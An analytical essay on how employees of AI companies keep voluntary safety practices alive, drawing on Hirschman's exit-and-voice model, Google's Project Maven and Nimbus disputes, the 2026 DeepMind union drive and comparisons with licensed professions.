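# Employee Activism, Researcher Mobility and the Survival of AI Safety Norms

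## How can a company's staff keep a safety practice alive?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence do a lot of safety work that the law doesn't require. They test new models for dangerous abilities, keep some of them from the public and invite outsiders to look for faults. Managers partly determine whether this work continues when it conflicts with a launch, but so do the researchers and engineers under them, who can object, go to the press or resign. Staff have done all three since at least 2018, when about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense.

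### Norms, written commitments and law

A safety norm is a practice that people in AI development expect of one another, whether or not a rule requires it. One example is testing a model before release, for instance to see whether it could help someone break into a computer network, and holding it back if the results are worrying. Another is letting an evaluator independent of the developer (METR is the best known) examine a model or an incident. An engineer who skipped either step would expect colleagues to ask why, including those at rival companies.

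A written commitment is a safety promise that a company has published and can amend. Many are scaling policies, which require stronger safeguards as models gain more dangerous capabilities. A norm and a commitment often cover the same practice, but one can change without the other. A company can delete a testing requirement from its policy while the testing team keeps running the test, or leave the policy on its website while the test shrinks from two weeks to an afternoon.

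Law differs from both because somebody outside the company can enforce it, but staff pressure may still be needed. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that states often gain more from relying on powerful companies than from constraining them, so they write AI rules with gaps and enforce them unevenly. Reis concludes that governance alone will not secure responsible development and that pressure from workers must complement it. This is a position paper based on international political economy theory, and it doesn't measure how much workers achieve.

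### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for that pressure come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked in a 1970 book what people do when a firm, organisation or state they deal with gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change things from within by complaint, petition or bargaining, which he called voice. He used loyalty to mean an attachment that makes a person more likely to stay and complain than to leave.

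Hirschman mostly had customers and members in mind, and an employee who complains runs risks that a customer doesn't. But one of his later observations bears directly on safety. In a 1974 essay that reused the title of his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) wrote that customers stop buying a food product when it starts to taste worse but protest when it turns out to be a health hazard. Similarly, people avoid buying ugly cars but campaign against unsafe ones. Speaking up normally takes time and effort, and most people would rather leave it to someone else. When the public interest is at stake, though, some people find campaigning worthwhile in itself, so the effort becomes less of a burden or none at all.

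The essay also explains that leaving quietly achieves little because the people in charge learn almost nothing about what went wrong. If unhappy customers move among equally unsatisfactory suppliers, each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them and may not notice the discontent. The market for AI researchers can look similar. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), a Chinese commentary on AI pay, reports, citing counts by People in AI, that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. These totals would not reveal whether any of the 785 left over safety.

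Exit does more when it remains a threat. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned Hirschman's scheme into a small game between a government and a citizen, and the structure carries over to an employer and a researcher, though only by analogy. Suppose a company drops a pre-release test to save time. Call the value of the saving 1, and suppose the researcher minds the loss of the test by the same amount. Her best alternative to staying and putting up with it is worth E to her. Objecting costs her c, in effort and in standing with her manager. Keeping her, content or not, is worth L to the company. The game can end in five ways:

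| What happens | Researcher gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves without objecting | E | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| She objects and the company restores the test | 1 − c | L |
| She objects, the company ignores her, she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She objects, the company ignores her, she stays | −c | 1 + L |

The solution starts with the last decision, whether the researcher leaves after the company has ignored her objection. She leaves only if E is greater than 0. If it isn't, the company can keep both the saving and the researcher, so it has no reason to listen. If it is, the company must choose between the saving, worth 1, and the researcher, worth L, and it gives way only when L is greater than 1. Voice therefore works only when she has somewhere better to go and the company needs her more than it needs the saving. A good outside option is necessary but not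 sufficient in this model, whereas many writers after Hirschman treated it as a source of power on its own.

If E is 0.3, c is 0.2 and L is 2, she objects, the company restores the test, and she ends up with 0.8. If L is 0.5 instead, the company would let her go rather than restore the test, so she leaves without objecting. If L is 2 but E is 0.9, the company would still restore the test if she objected, but objecting would get her only 0.8, so she takes the other job and the test lapses. A strong outside offer therefore helps a researcher get the company to listen, but a very strong one can lead her to leave without objecting.

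Clark, Golder and Golder use "loyalty" in a bleaker sense than Hirschman does. People in their model accept the change and carry on because they have no power to do otherwise. Hirschman argued that people with nowhere to go can use voice with special energy, and pointed to the party activists who won the US presidential nominations for Barry Goldwater in 1964 and George McGovern in 1972. But party activists help to choose the candidate, whereas AI researchers do not usually vote on releases, so Clark, Golder and Golder's model seems the better guide inside a company. Neither version deserves much trust as a forecast. Dowding, John, Mergoupis and colleagues (2000) reviewed three decades of work on Hirschman's scheme in *Exit, voice and loyalty* and found the results "somewhat disappointing" next to the original insight, partly because exit and voice each cover several different things.

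### Belfield's account of bargaining power

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Haydn Belfield (2020), a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why AI workers had been winning arguments with their employers. He points to conditions much like the two in the model and adds a third, that the workers acted together. The paper opens with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that there are too few researchers to go around and so "researchers individually have a lot of power".

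Belfield defined bargaining power as how much harm each side can do by refusing to agree, and how well it can withstand the harm to itself. He then considered five conditions from earlier research on unions and employers, and four favoured the staff. The companies sold services that need constant upkeep, often to the general public, so a dispute with staff harmed them quickly and publicly. They depended on highly skilled people and could not run on a skeleton crew. Demand for those people exceeded supply, as shown by pay of $300,000 to $500,000 a year for specialists with little industry experience. The staff also seemed willing to act. In a small UK survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers overall. The fifth condition, the structure of bargaining, favoured the employers, because few tech workers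 belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements that bound them even after they left.

AI researchers were willing to act in large part because they shared a culture. They went to the same few conferences, published on the same open sites and knew many of the same people, so a campaign could spread well beyond one employer. In April 2018 fifty people pledged to boycott all work with KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre it ran with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons.

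Belfield also pointed out that staff can act as veto players, a political science term for anyone who must agree before a change can happen. He applied it to military AI, which management and the government wanted and many employees refused to build. This suggests that staff can defend an existing safety test more easily than they can introduce a new one, since defending it only requires them to refuse to go along with its removal.

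Universities were training many more machine-learning specialists, and a larger supply would weaken each one's position unless demand grew as fast. A bigger community whose members had not spent years at the same small conferences might also be less united, although ethics courses might counter this. He did not predict whether demand would keep up or whether the community would stay united.

### Which of these conditions still hold in 2026?

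Scarcity gives staff leverage, at least at the top. A headhunter quoted in 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* estimated that only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. In the United States, Curi (2026) reported for the news site Axios in October, in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at their companies. According to 72news.ru's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026), a Russian summary of the Axios report, pay packages reach hundreds of millions of dollars, and the companies need their leading scientists' approval for any deal with the Trump administration or with one another. The summary also credits researchers with helping to move OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, from resisting regulation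 towards working with lawmakers in several states. That is a journalist's judgement, and OpenAI may have had other reasons.

These people can credibly threaten to leave. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) reported in August that Google had just lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Researchers told reporters that they cared about access to computing power and freedom to follow their own approach as well as money.

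Employers' dependence on their staff is less secure. According to 宁明亮Seerning, a company pays people according to what it would lose if a rival hired them, so the premium goes to whichever job is currently the bottleneck, and it falls when the bottleneck moves or companies run short of cash. Exame reported that some researchers also expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI systems take over part of the work of building models, and want to make their money before then.

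In the game, L is also specific to each person. A company may be desperate to keep someone who can lead pre-training but not mind much if it loses someone who runs safety tests. If so, the leverage Belfield described protects a safety practice only when the people who are hard to replace care about it too.

Cohesion is the hardest to judge. In late 2025 Reis wrote that worker resistance seemed to have lessened, citing the big AI companies' growing military work and the muted reaction to it. Less than a year later, Axios described a rebellion. Both may be right, since a few famous researchers can attract a lot of attention even when most of the workforce has gone quiet. Growth is testing the shared culture, as Belfield feared. According to People in AI, Anthropic's research staff grew by a net 150% or so, and median tenure is 0.8 years. Exame, relaying Axios, reported that chief executive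 Dario Amodei worries about recruits who come for the pay and not the mission.

Employers also still have a structural advantage. OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling confidential information, and 72news.ru presents the dismissals as a sign of how much dissent the company will tolerate.

### Three routes

Staff can carry a norm by pressing their employer, by warning outsiders, or by taking the practice with them to a new employer.

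Staff can press their employer by objecting in a meeting, signing a petition or refusing to work on something. Hirschman called this kind of pressure "voice." It is easy to try, and it gives the employer detailed information because the people objecting know which test the company has cut and why it matters. It depends on the conditions above, and it stops when the people applying it leave.

A warning to outsiders, such as journalists, legislators or the public, brings in people who don't depend on the company for a salary. It often comes with a resignation, and then it explains why the employee left, which a silent resignation doesn't. Clark, Golder and Golder left the harm a protest does to the government out of their game, because the government suffers it however it responds, so it can't affect the choice. By the same reasoning, bad publicity that the company will suffer anyway gives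 it no reason to restore a test, but the company does have a reason if a customer will come back or a legislator will drop a bill once the test is restored.

Staff could spread a safety norm by moving to another company, as they already spread technical know-how. 华尔街见闻 describes researchers who carry training "recipes" between Chinese companies. These recipes consist of knowledge about data mixtures and failed experiments that never gets fully written down, and some of it leaks as early as the job interview. But the new employer has paid for the recipe and wants to use it, and may well see a two-week safety test as an unwanted delay.

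### When has a norm survived?

Any of the three routes can produce an early success, such as a promise or a new testing team, but it is harder to make a norm survive. A norm has survived if the practice continues after it becomes burdensome and after its first advocates have left.

Suppose a company spends two weeks testing every model. If it has no serious competitor, this is little evidence that the norm is firmly established. Stronger evidence would be that it keeps testing when a rival is about to launch a similar product and it may lose its lead by waiting. The practice also has to stop depending on its founder, or it will end when she leaves. After that, somebody else has to insist that the testing continues and stays thorough, since a test can keep its name and lose most of its content.

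Even when a safety practice survives, the staff may not be the reason, because the company might have adopted it anyway. Business customers may demand testing, or management may fear a scandal. Exame notes that Anthropic markets itself as the company that develops AI cautiously and that its value depends on this, which would give its managers a commercial reason to keep testing even without pressure from employees. Crediting the staff requires some evidence that the company would otherwise have acted differently, such as a decision it reversed after a protest, or a comparable company with a less vocal workforce that dropped the practice.

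It is also easy to underestimate staff influence. In Clark, Golder and Golder's model, silence doesn't show whether the powerful side is independent of the other, and a resignation doesn't show that an objection would have failed, since the person may have had a very good offer. A company that expects a revolt may also never propose cutting a safety test. That influence leaves no petition or news story, so a record of open disputes will miss it.

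## What did Google's staff win over Project Maven, and how long did it last?

In June 2018 Google's staff won two concessions within a week. The company agreed to let its Project Maven contract lapse, and it published a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Google let the contract expire in 2019 as agreed, but it withdrew the pledge in February 2025. Staff have protested against military work several times since 2018 but have won much less. In 2026 a group of staff in London turned to trade unions after petitions had failed.

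Refusing weapons work differs from testing a model before release. But no law required the refusal, staff pressed for it, and enough years have passed to see what happened once it became inconvenient.

### The contract, the letter and the decision not to renew

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence, beginning with drone video. Drones recorded far more footage than analysts could watch, so the software would pick out vehicles, people and other objects for them. Google supplied machine-learning tools and engineering help, and described the work as non-offensive because the software only flagged images for a person to review. Opponents inside Google thought that finding things in drone footage was an early step towards striking them, no matter who made the final decision.

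Most employees first heard of the contract in late February 2018, when a description of it circulated on an internal mailing list. Press reports followed in early March. Opponents then wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About 3,000 employees had signed by the time newspapers printed the letter in April, and later press counts reached about 4,000. In May the press reported that about a dozen employees had resigned over the contract.

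On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it expired the following year. Google therefore kept working on Maven for some months after the protesters won, and accounts differ on when it left. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, for example, dates the withdrawal to 2019.

Staff pressure is the best explanation for the reversal. Managers had sought the contract and defended it for about three months, and Greene reportedly told the meeting that the backlash had been terrible for the company. The Pentagon still wanted Google's help, and no law prevented Google from providing it. Google also had reason to give in, because the contract was small beside its other business and the people objecting were hard to replace. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, Google had a large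 L and little to gain from holding out.

### What the pledge allowed

Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June 2018. In them, Google pledged not to use AI to build weapons, other technology whose main purpose is to injure people, or surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

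The signatories had asked Google to go much further and never build warfare technology. It isn't even clear that the pledge would have ruled out Maven, because Google had always maintained that the software helped people review video, and a program that sorts video is not obviously a weapon. Google also decided how to interpret the pledge and could change its text.

The pledge had some effect at first. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, and said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been the deciding reason.

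Google then steadily rebuilt its military business and competed with Amazon and Microsoft for defence cloud contracts, according to Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, an AFP report. Google could do much of this with the pledge still in place, since selling computing power to an army is not the same as building it a weapon.

Google quietly removed the weapons and surveillance pledge from its public website in February 2025, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments to support national security. The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. It survived while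 defence work was a small business that Google could do without, and Google dropped it when it wanted that business badly enough. The previous section described that point as the real test of a norm.

Maven continued with other contractors, most prominently Palantir, and Computer Weekly notes that the system has reportedly been used to help with targeting in the Iran war. If the signatories wanted to keep Google out of it, they succeeded, but they did not stop the Pentagon from getting the software. One company's refusal of a weapons contract mostly changes the supplier, which is one reason some later campaigns addressed several companies at once. Rivals' choices matter less for a practice like pre-release testing, because a company that keeps testing makes its own model safer even if its rivals do nothing.

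### Project Nimbus and the dismissals of 2024

Google signed its next contested contract, Project Nimbus, in 2021, while the pledge was still in effect. Google and Amazon agreed to supply Israel's government, including its military, with cloud computing and AI tools for $1.2 billion. Some employees objected early on, and objections grew much louder after the war in Gaza began in 2023.

In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices. The company dismissed 28 people who had taken part in protests against the contract, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). Google said at the time that protesters had occupied offices and impeded their colleagues' work. The campaign behind the sit-ins called the dismissals retaliation and said some of those dismissed had not joined the sit-ins.

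Google and its critics also disagree about what Nimbus is for. A DeepMind employee quoted by Computer Weekly said managers had repeatedly told staff that the Israeli work was administrative. The employee, who accuses Israel of genocide, answered that even administrative help makes a military campaign cheaper and faster. So the employee could accept the managers' description of the software and still object to Google selling it.

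The Nimbus contract survived. The Maven protesters had signed a letter, while the Nimbus protesters held sit-ins at offices, but this difference in tactics may not explain the outcome, because DeepMind employees who signed petitions fared no better. One anonymous employee told The National that two petitions had each drawn hundreds of signatures, that management ignored both, and that the communications team wrote the answers to questions at company meetings. Google has said publicly that it values constructive dialogue with its staff.

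### Abdalla's count of worker actions

Nimbus might be a special case, so it helps to look beyond a few famous disputes. In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (2025), Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Alberta, counted the political and workplace actions by Google and Microsoft employees that American newspapers had reported. In March 2025 he searched a newspaper archive going back to the 1980s for articles about employees of the two companies, and the search returned 11,859 articles. He and a colleague used the headlines to narrow these to 1,201, read those in full and kept 154. These described 153 separate actions, including lawsuits, leaks, petitions and resignations.

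Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s, around the time of Maven, and then fell. Google's employees were more active than Microsoft's. Most of the activity had little to do with how customers used the technology. Pay, benefits and employment status accounted for 43 actions, and diversity or identity for 24. Opposition to war and support for Palestinians together accounted for 22, or 14%. None of the leading causes Abdalla lists concerns whether an AI system is safe.

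After early protests, Google quickly gave up Project Maven and cancelled Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Abdalla argues that companies have since adapted by retaliating more against activists and signing contracts with clauses that stop them from cancelling because of pressure from workers.

Either response would be enough to change the result of Clark, Golder and Golder's game. Suppose the risk of dismissal raises the cost of objecting from 0.2 to 0.8 for the researcher in the previous section, whose objection got the safety test restored. Objecting would now get her only 0.2, less than the 0.3 her other job is worth, so she takes that job and says nothing. Or suppose the cost of objecting stays at 0.2, but the company has signed a clause that would reduce its payoff by 1.5 if it gave way. Giving way would leave it with 0.5 instead of 2, while letting her go would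 leave it with 1, so it would ignore her. She can foresee this and again leaves without objecting, so in neither case is there a protest for newspapers to report.

That makes the fall in Abdalla's numbers hard to interpret. Staff may have become frightened or content, or editors may have lost interest. Abdalla says he cannot correct for what newspapers choose to print. He covers two companies and relies on American papers, so he would miss a petition that never leaked. His search also ended before the disputes of 2026.

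Abdalla's figures count actions, not results, so they can't show that protests succeed less often than they used to. He supports that claim with examples, mainly the contrast of Maven and Dragonfly with what came later. The contrast is real but rests on few cases, and Abdalla writes as an ally of the activists and says he wants to make their actions more effective. The best reason to believe him is that Google's conduct in 2024 and 2026 fits his account well.

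### The classified-work agreement of 2026

Mint reports that in April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, but Google went ahead with it.

The Maven letter had several times as many signatures, from a much smaller company. But the later letter probably failed less because of numbers than because refusing the Pentagon had become riskier by 2026. According to Novara Media's *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise* (2026), the Pentagon confirmed agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business at the same time, and said they would help make the US military an "AI-first fighting force". Anthropic had refused comparable terms. In response, the Pentagon ordered the military and all defence contractors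 to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic was challenging in court when Mint reported on it in May. Google's managers could see what had happened to a rival that refused, an example they did not have in 2018.

Google says it kept its limits. It told Gizmodo that it was proud to support national security alongside other leading laboratories, citing work such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation for diplomats, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. It also said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

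The staff worry about who decides what counts as appropriate. Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, relaying a report in The Information, says that the agreements contain similar wording on oversight but give Google and the other companies no "right to control or veto" what the government does with their systems. If so, Google's limit depends on its customer's judgment. The 2018 pledge covered Google's own conduct, and Google could at least decide for itself whether a project broke it. The pledge also ruled out weapons, whereas the wording Google now endorses would allow an autonomous weapon with enough human oversight.

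Some employees decided that another petition was pointless.

### The union drive at DeepMind

DeepMind is based in London, and British law gives unions a way to force an employer to negotiate. In spring 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. Engadget, citing The Guardian, dates the vote to April, when reports of the coming Pentagon deal were already circulating, but the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) dates it to May. By 5 May the CWU and a second union, Unite, had written to Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK, asking her to recognise them as representing at least 1,000 staff. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, writes that this would be the first union at a frontier AI laboratory in the world.

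Only existing union members could vote, so an enthusiastic minority could easily have produced the 98% figure. A Google DeepMind spokesperson pointed out that there had been "no vote to unionise" among the staff as a whole.

Computer Weekly reports that the employees want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent body to oversee ethics, and give each person the right to refuse work on moral grounds. An employee writing for ZNetwork also asked for assurances about redundancies caused by automation. A restored pledge alone would return them to their position in 2018, relying on a text that Google could delete again. The oversight body and the right of refusal seem intended to fix that by giving people outside senior management a say.

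The campaign also considered "research strikes", in which staff would stop work likely to improve products such as Gemini. One employee told The National that this would be an option if Google ignored concerns raised through the union. The tactic makes sense for staff whose main value to Google is their work on the next model. Users would notice nothing for a while, but Google could fall behind its competitors.

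On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to negotiate through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this opened a window of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could go to the Central Arbitration Committee, the independent body that can order an employer to recognise a union. The spokesperson quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) described the rejected request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", with no mention of the military.

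The same two unions had already sought recognition at Google's wider British business. Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records a decision on that application, published in November 2025. The application evidently did not lead to recognition, since Google said in May 2026 that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union.

### What a recognised union can bargain over in Britain

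Google's phrase about pay, hours and holiday matters because a union can win recognition in two ways that give it different rights. *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a guide for employers by the London law firm Lewis Silkin, sets out the rules.

An employer can recognise a union by agreement, and the two sides can then bargain over any of the subjects listed in British law: terms and conditions of employment, physical working conditions, hiring and dismissal, the allocation of work or duties, discipline, union membership and facilities for union officials. Alternatively, the union can apply to the Committee for an order, which the firm describes as granting recognition for certain limited purposes. These are pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to add more. Unions write their requests to match. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks employees to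 support bargaining over pay, hours and holidays.

Most of what the DeepMind staff want lies outside the narrow list, and some of it may lie outside the long one. On a plain reading of the rules, the demands fall out like this:

| Demand | Pay, hours and holidays? | The longer list? |
|---|---|---|
| End use by the Israeli and US militaries | No | Doubtful, since it concerns customers |
| Restore the weapons and surveillance pledge | No | Doubtful, for the same reason |
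| Independent ethics body | No | Doubtful |
| Individual right to refuse work on moral grounds | No | Probably, as allocation of work or duties |
| Assurances about redundancies from automation | No | Yes, as dismissal |

The right to refuse is therefore the demand most worth watching. It concerns what an individual employee has to do, which unions ordinarily negotiate, and it could last longer than the pledge did. Lewis Silkin notes that most collective agreements in Britain are binding "in honour only", so a union can't sue when an employer breaks one and has to rely on industrial action. But terms from a collective agreement can become part of each employee's own contract, which the employee can enforce in court. If a right to refuse military work entered DeepMind's contracts this way, Google could not remove it by editing a web page.

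Recognition would also bring smaller benefits. The employer must give a recognised union the information it needs for bargaining, within limits, and consult it on collective redundancies. If the union asks, the employer must also consult it on health and safety, though this covers the safety of staff at work, not the safety of the models they build.

To apply to the Committee, a union must show that at least 10% of the relevant group are members and that no other independent union already represents any of them. At an office of 1,000 to 1,200 people, that means 100 to 120 members. The Committee then checks that the group makes sense as a bargaining unit, so that a union can't pick only the teams where it is popular. The government may lower the 10% threshold to as little as 2%, but Lewis Silkin does not know whether or when it will.

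British law has already led Google to give another union, Prospect, access to its staff. In November 2026 the two made an agreement that would let Prospect speak to Google employees across the UK, according to *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026). UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, relaying The Guardian, says that the deal covers about 7,000 people and leaves out DeepMind, for which a separate arrangement was expected. Google said it signed to comply with the Employment Rights Act, which gives unions a right of access to workplaces. Access is far short of recognition, since Prospect can hold meetings and recruit but Google does not have to negotiate with it. Still, Google granted access without a mass petition, and it can't withdraw the legal duty behind it as it withdrew the AI Principles.

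### Sofia Liguori's resignation

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who supported the union drive, resigned from DeepMind in October 2026 while the drive continued. She told her story to The Intercept that month (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She had joined in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently through the grid. Learning about Project Nimbus made her question her role at the company. The day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement in April, she stopped work, using a mixture of sick leave and holiday. When she resigned, she sent colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human".

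Biddle contrasts her with the AI researchers who had recently quit out of fear that AI might one day turn against humanity. Liguori objected to what her employer was already doing. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, an article for the newsletter Hard Reset, that she resigned because she thought the military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated decisions to kill. Her concern overlaps with that of people who worry about more distant dangers, since human control over powerful systems is central to both. Google says it supports human oversight of such weapons, so the two sides disagree about whether the contracts ensure it.

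Her resignation did not end the contract, but it may have affected how DeepMind treats its employees. Liguori published DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers, which contains a nondisparagement clause that forbids them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind is now considering amending the clause in existing employment agreements. Employees still at the company also told Steinhorn that the bad publicity might have made managers more cautious with the union.

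If DeepMind does amend the clause, Liguori will have achieved more by leaving than the 600 signatories did with their letter. But hers would also be an easier concession for the company to make, because Google can let former staff criticise it without losing a customer. If it ended the Pentagon agreement, it would lose a very large one and might also be treated as Anthropic was.

### The ballot

When Steinhorn's article appeared on 1 December 2026, DeepMind's London staff expected to vote soon on whether the unions should represent them. Steinhorn puts the number of staff at 1,200, while the unions said 1,000 in May. The unions will win if more people vote yes than no, and the organisers hope more than half the office will vote.

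They have reasons for confidence. DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, and Steinhorn reports that its human resources team worries a lot about people leaving. Some employees want to organise now, before automation weakens their position. Steinhorn is sympathetic to the campaign, and her account of the mood inside the company comes from the campaign's supporters.

A recent vote at another company is a reason not to read too much into the 98%. In November the British staff of Rockstar Games, which makes the *Grand Theft Auto* series, voted on recognising a union. Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026) reports that the union lost by three to one on a turnout of 93.2%. It lost despite having an active membership and a live grievance over Rockstar's dismissal of 31 union members the year before. The vote concerned a different employer and different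 issues, mainly pay and conditions, so it can't predict DeepMind's result, but it does show how much the most committed employees can differ from most of their colleagues.

Even if the union wins recognition, it may not get a say over military work. DeepMind argues, according to Steinhorn, that the union could negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts or technologies staff should work on. On the narrow route to recognition, the company is largely right about the law. The union could still ask for a right to refuse military work, but Google would be free to say no unless it feared a research strike or a run of resignations more than it wanted the Pentagon's business.

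## Does professional identity make researchers act on safety?

The DeepMind staff who want a right to refuse military work have to win it from Google. A doctor whose hospital asks her to do something dangerous can appeal to an outside regulator, which sets the standards of her profession and can end her career if she breaks them. AI researchers have no such regulator, but many have a professional identity, a sense of belonging to an occupation with its own standards, distinct from loyalty to an employer. If that identity made them insist on safety tests, a safety norm could outlast a change of management.

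Studies of this question often treat holding a concern, voicing it, and getting the product changed as the same thing, but someone who does one of these may never do the next.

### How licensed professions enforce their standards

| | Medicine | Engineering | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits members? | State medical boards in the US, the General Medical Council in the UK | State boards in the US, mainly for engineers who approve works such as bridges | Nobody, beyond each employer's choice of whom to hire |
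| Who can expel them? | The state boards, or a tribunal in the UK | The state boards | Nobody |
| Does the law protect refusal? | Yes for some procedures, such as abortion, and unevenly for the rest | Unevenly | No general right, though some laws protect people who report dangers |

A licence changes the employer's options as well as the employee's. If an engineer refuses to approve a weak bridge, the builder can dismiss her, but the next engineer would risk his own licence by approving it. An AI company that dismisses a researcher for refusing to skip a safety test can replace her with someone who has no licence to lose. Professions also gained from this arrangement. Kremer explains in *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues*, course notes from the University of Calgary, that they used codes of ethics, review boards and the threat of sanctions to convince the public that they deserved to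 regulate themselves.

Engineers in industry are more like AI researchers than bridge engineers are, because many of them have no licence to lose. Most American states exempt from licensing people who design products for a manufacturer, including many who work on cars or aircraft. The council that writes the American engineering licensing exams introduced one in software engineering in 2013, but dropped it in 2019 after 81 candidates had taken it.

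Doctors who do research for companies can also find that their profession gives them little protection. In 1980 New Jersey's highest court ruled on the case of Grace Pierce, a doctor at the drug company Ortho who had objected to testing a medicine on patients because it contained a lot of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. Ortho took her off the project, and she resigned and sued. The court accepted that a professional code of ethics could sometimes support a claim of wrongful dismissal, but it rejected her claim because it saw the dispute as a difference of medical opinion. An AI researcher who thinks a model needs more testing, when her managers think it has had enough, would be in much the same position but without a medical licence.

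The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society for computing professionals, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and last revised it in 2018. The ACM can expel members who break the code, but programmers don't need to belong. In *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) call the enforcement weak and suggest that standards like those of medicine and law could protect workers as well as set a minimum for their conduct.

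It is also unclear how much such a code should cover. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) treats whether to build a tool as a question of business ethics, outside the developer's responsibility. On that view, professional standards would require a researcher to test a model properly but give her no special standing to say that the company shouldn't train it.

### What researchers can enforce without a licence

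Belfield describes AI researchers as an epistemic community, a political science term for a network of experts with recognised knowledge, shared beliefs and a common policy aim. Nobody can expel a researcher from such a network, but its members can refuse to hire them, work with them or publish their papers.

Reputational pressure can work quickly. The researchers who boycotted KAIST over its partnership with an arms company had no authority over the university, but it still gave them the assurance they wanted. They could boycott it only because they knew about the partnership. When a company cuts a safety test from two weeks to an afternoon, researchers elsewhere usually can't see it.

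Researchers can also turn down employers they disapprove of. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from software engineers. One questioned interviewers about each project and considered moving to another state because so many local jobs involved defence. Leaving a field was harder. An engineer who wanted to stop building war simulations found that his experience appealed mostly to other companies that built them.

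Employers can also use reputation against employees who raise concerns. After an engineer in the aid sector raised an ethical concern, a director told them that the sector was small and that their career in it was "pretty much over". A doctor who loses a job after complaining about safety usually keeps her licence, which other hospitals can check. A researcher depends more on references, which may have to come from the people she criticised.

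The research community has a say over work that researchers want to publish. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required authors to discuss the possible harms of their research, but this requirement did not cover work that companies kept private. Employers can also intervene before a paper reaches a conference. Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team at Google, lost her job in 2020 during a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) describes this as a firing, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

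### Does professional culture unite staff against management or with it?

Professional culture could partly replace formal rules if it led people to act together. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) argue in *Unlikely Organizers* that professional culture does this among American tech workers. In their account, workers with a professional interest in benefiting society protest when their employer does something they consider harmful. Protesting builds solidarity among participants and brings them into conflict with management, and some go on to labour activism.

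The main evidence is a regression analysis, which found that labour activism was more likely at a company six months to a year after employees took part in social activism there. DeepMind followed this order in 2026, when petitions against military work came before the union drive. The time lag makes it less likely that the unions caused the protests, but a third factor, such as an unpopular chief executive, could still have caused both. The analysis also doesn't measure whether companies that faced a protest and then a union drive changed any product.

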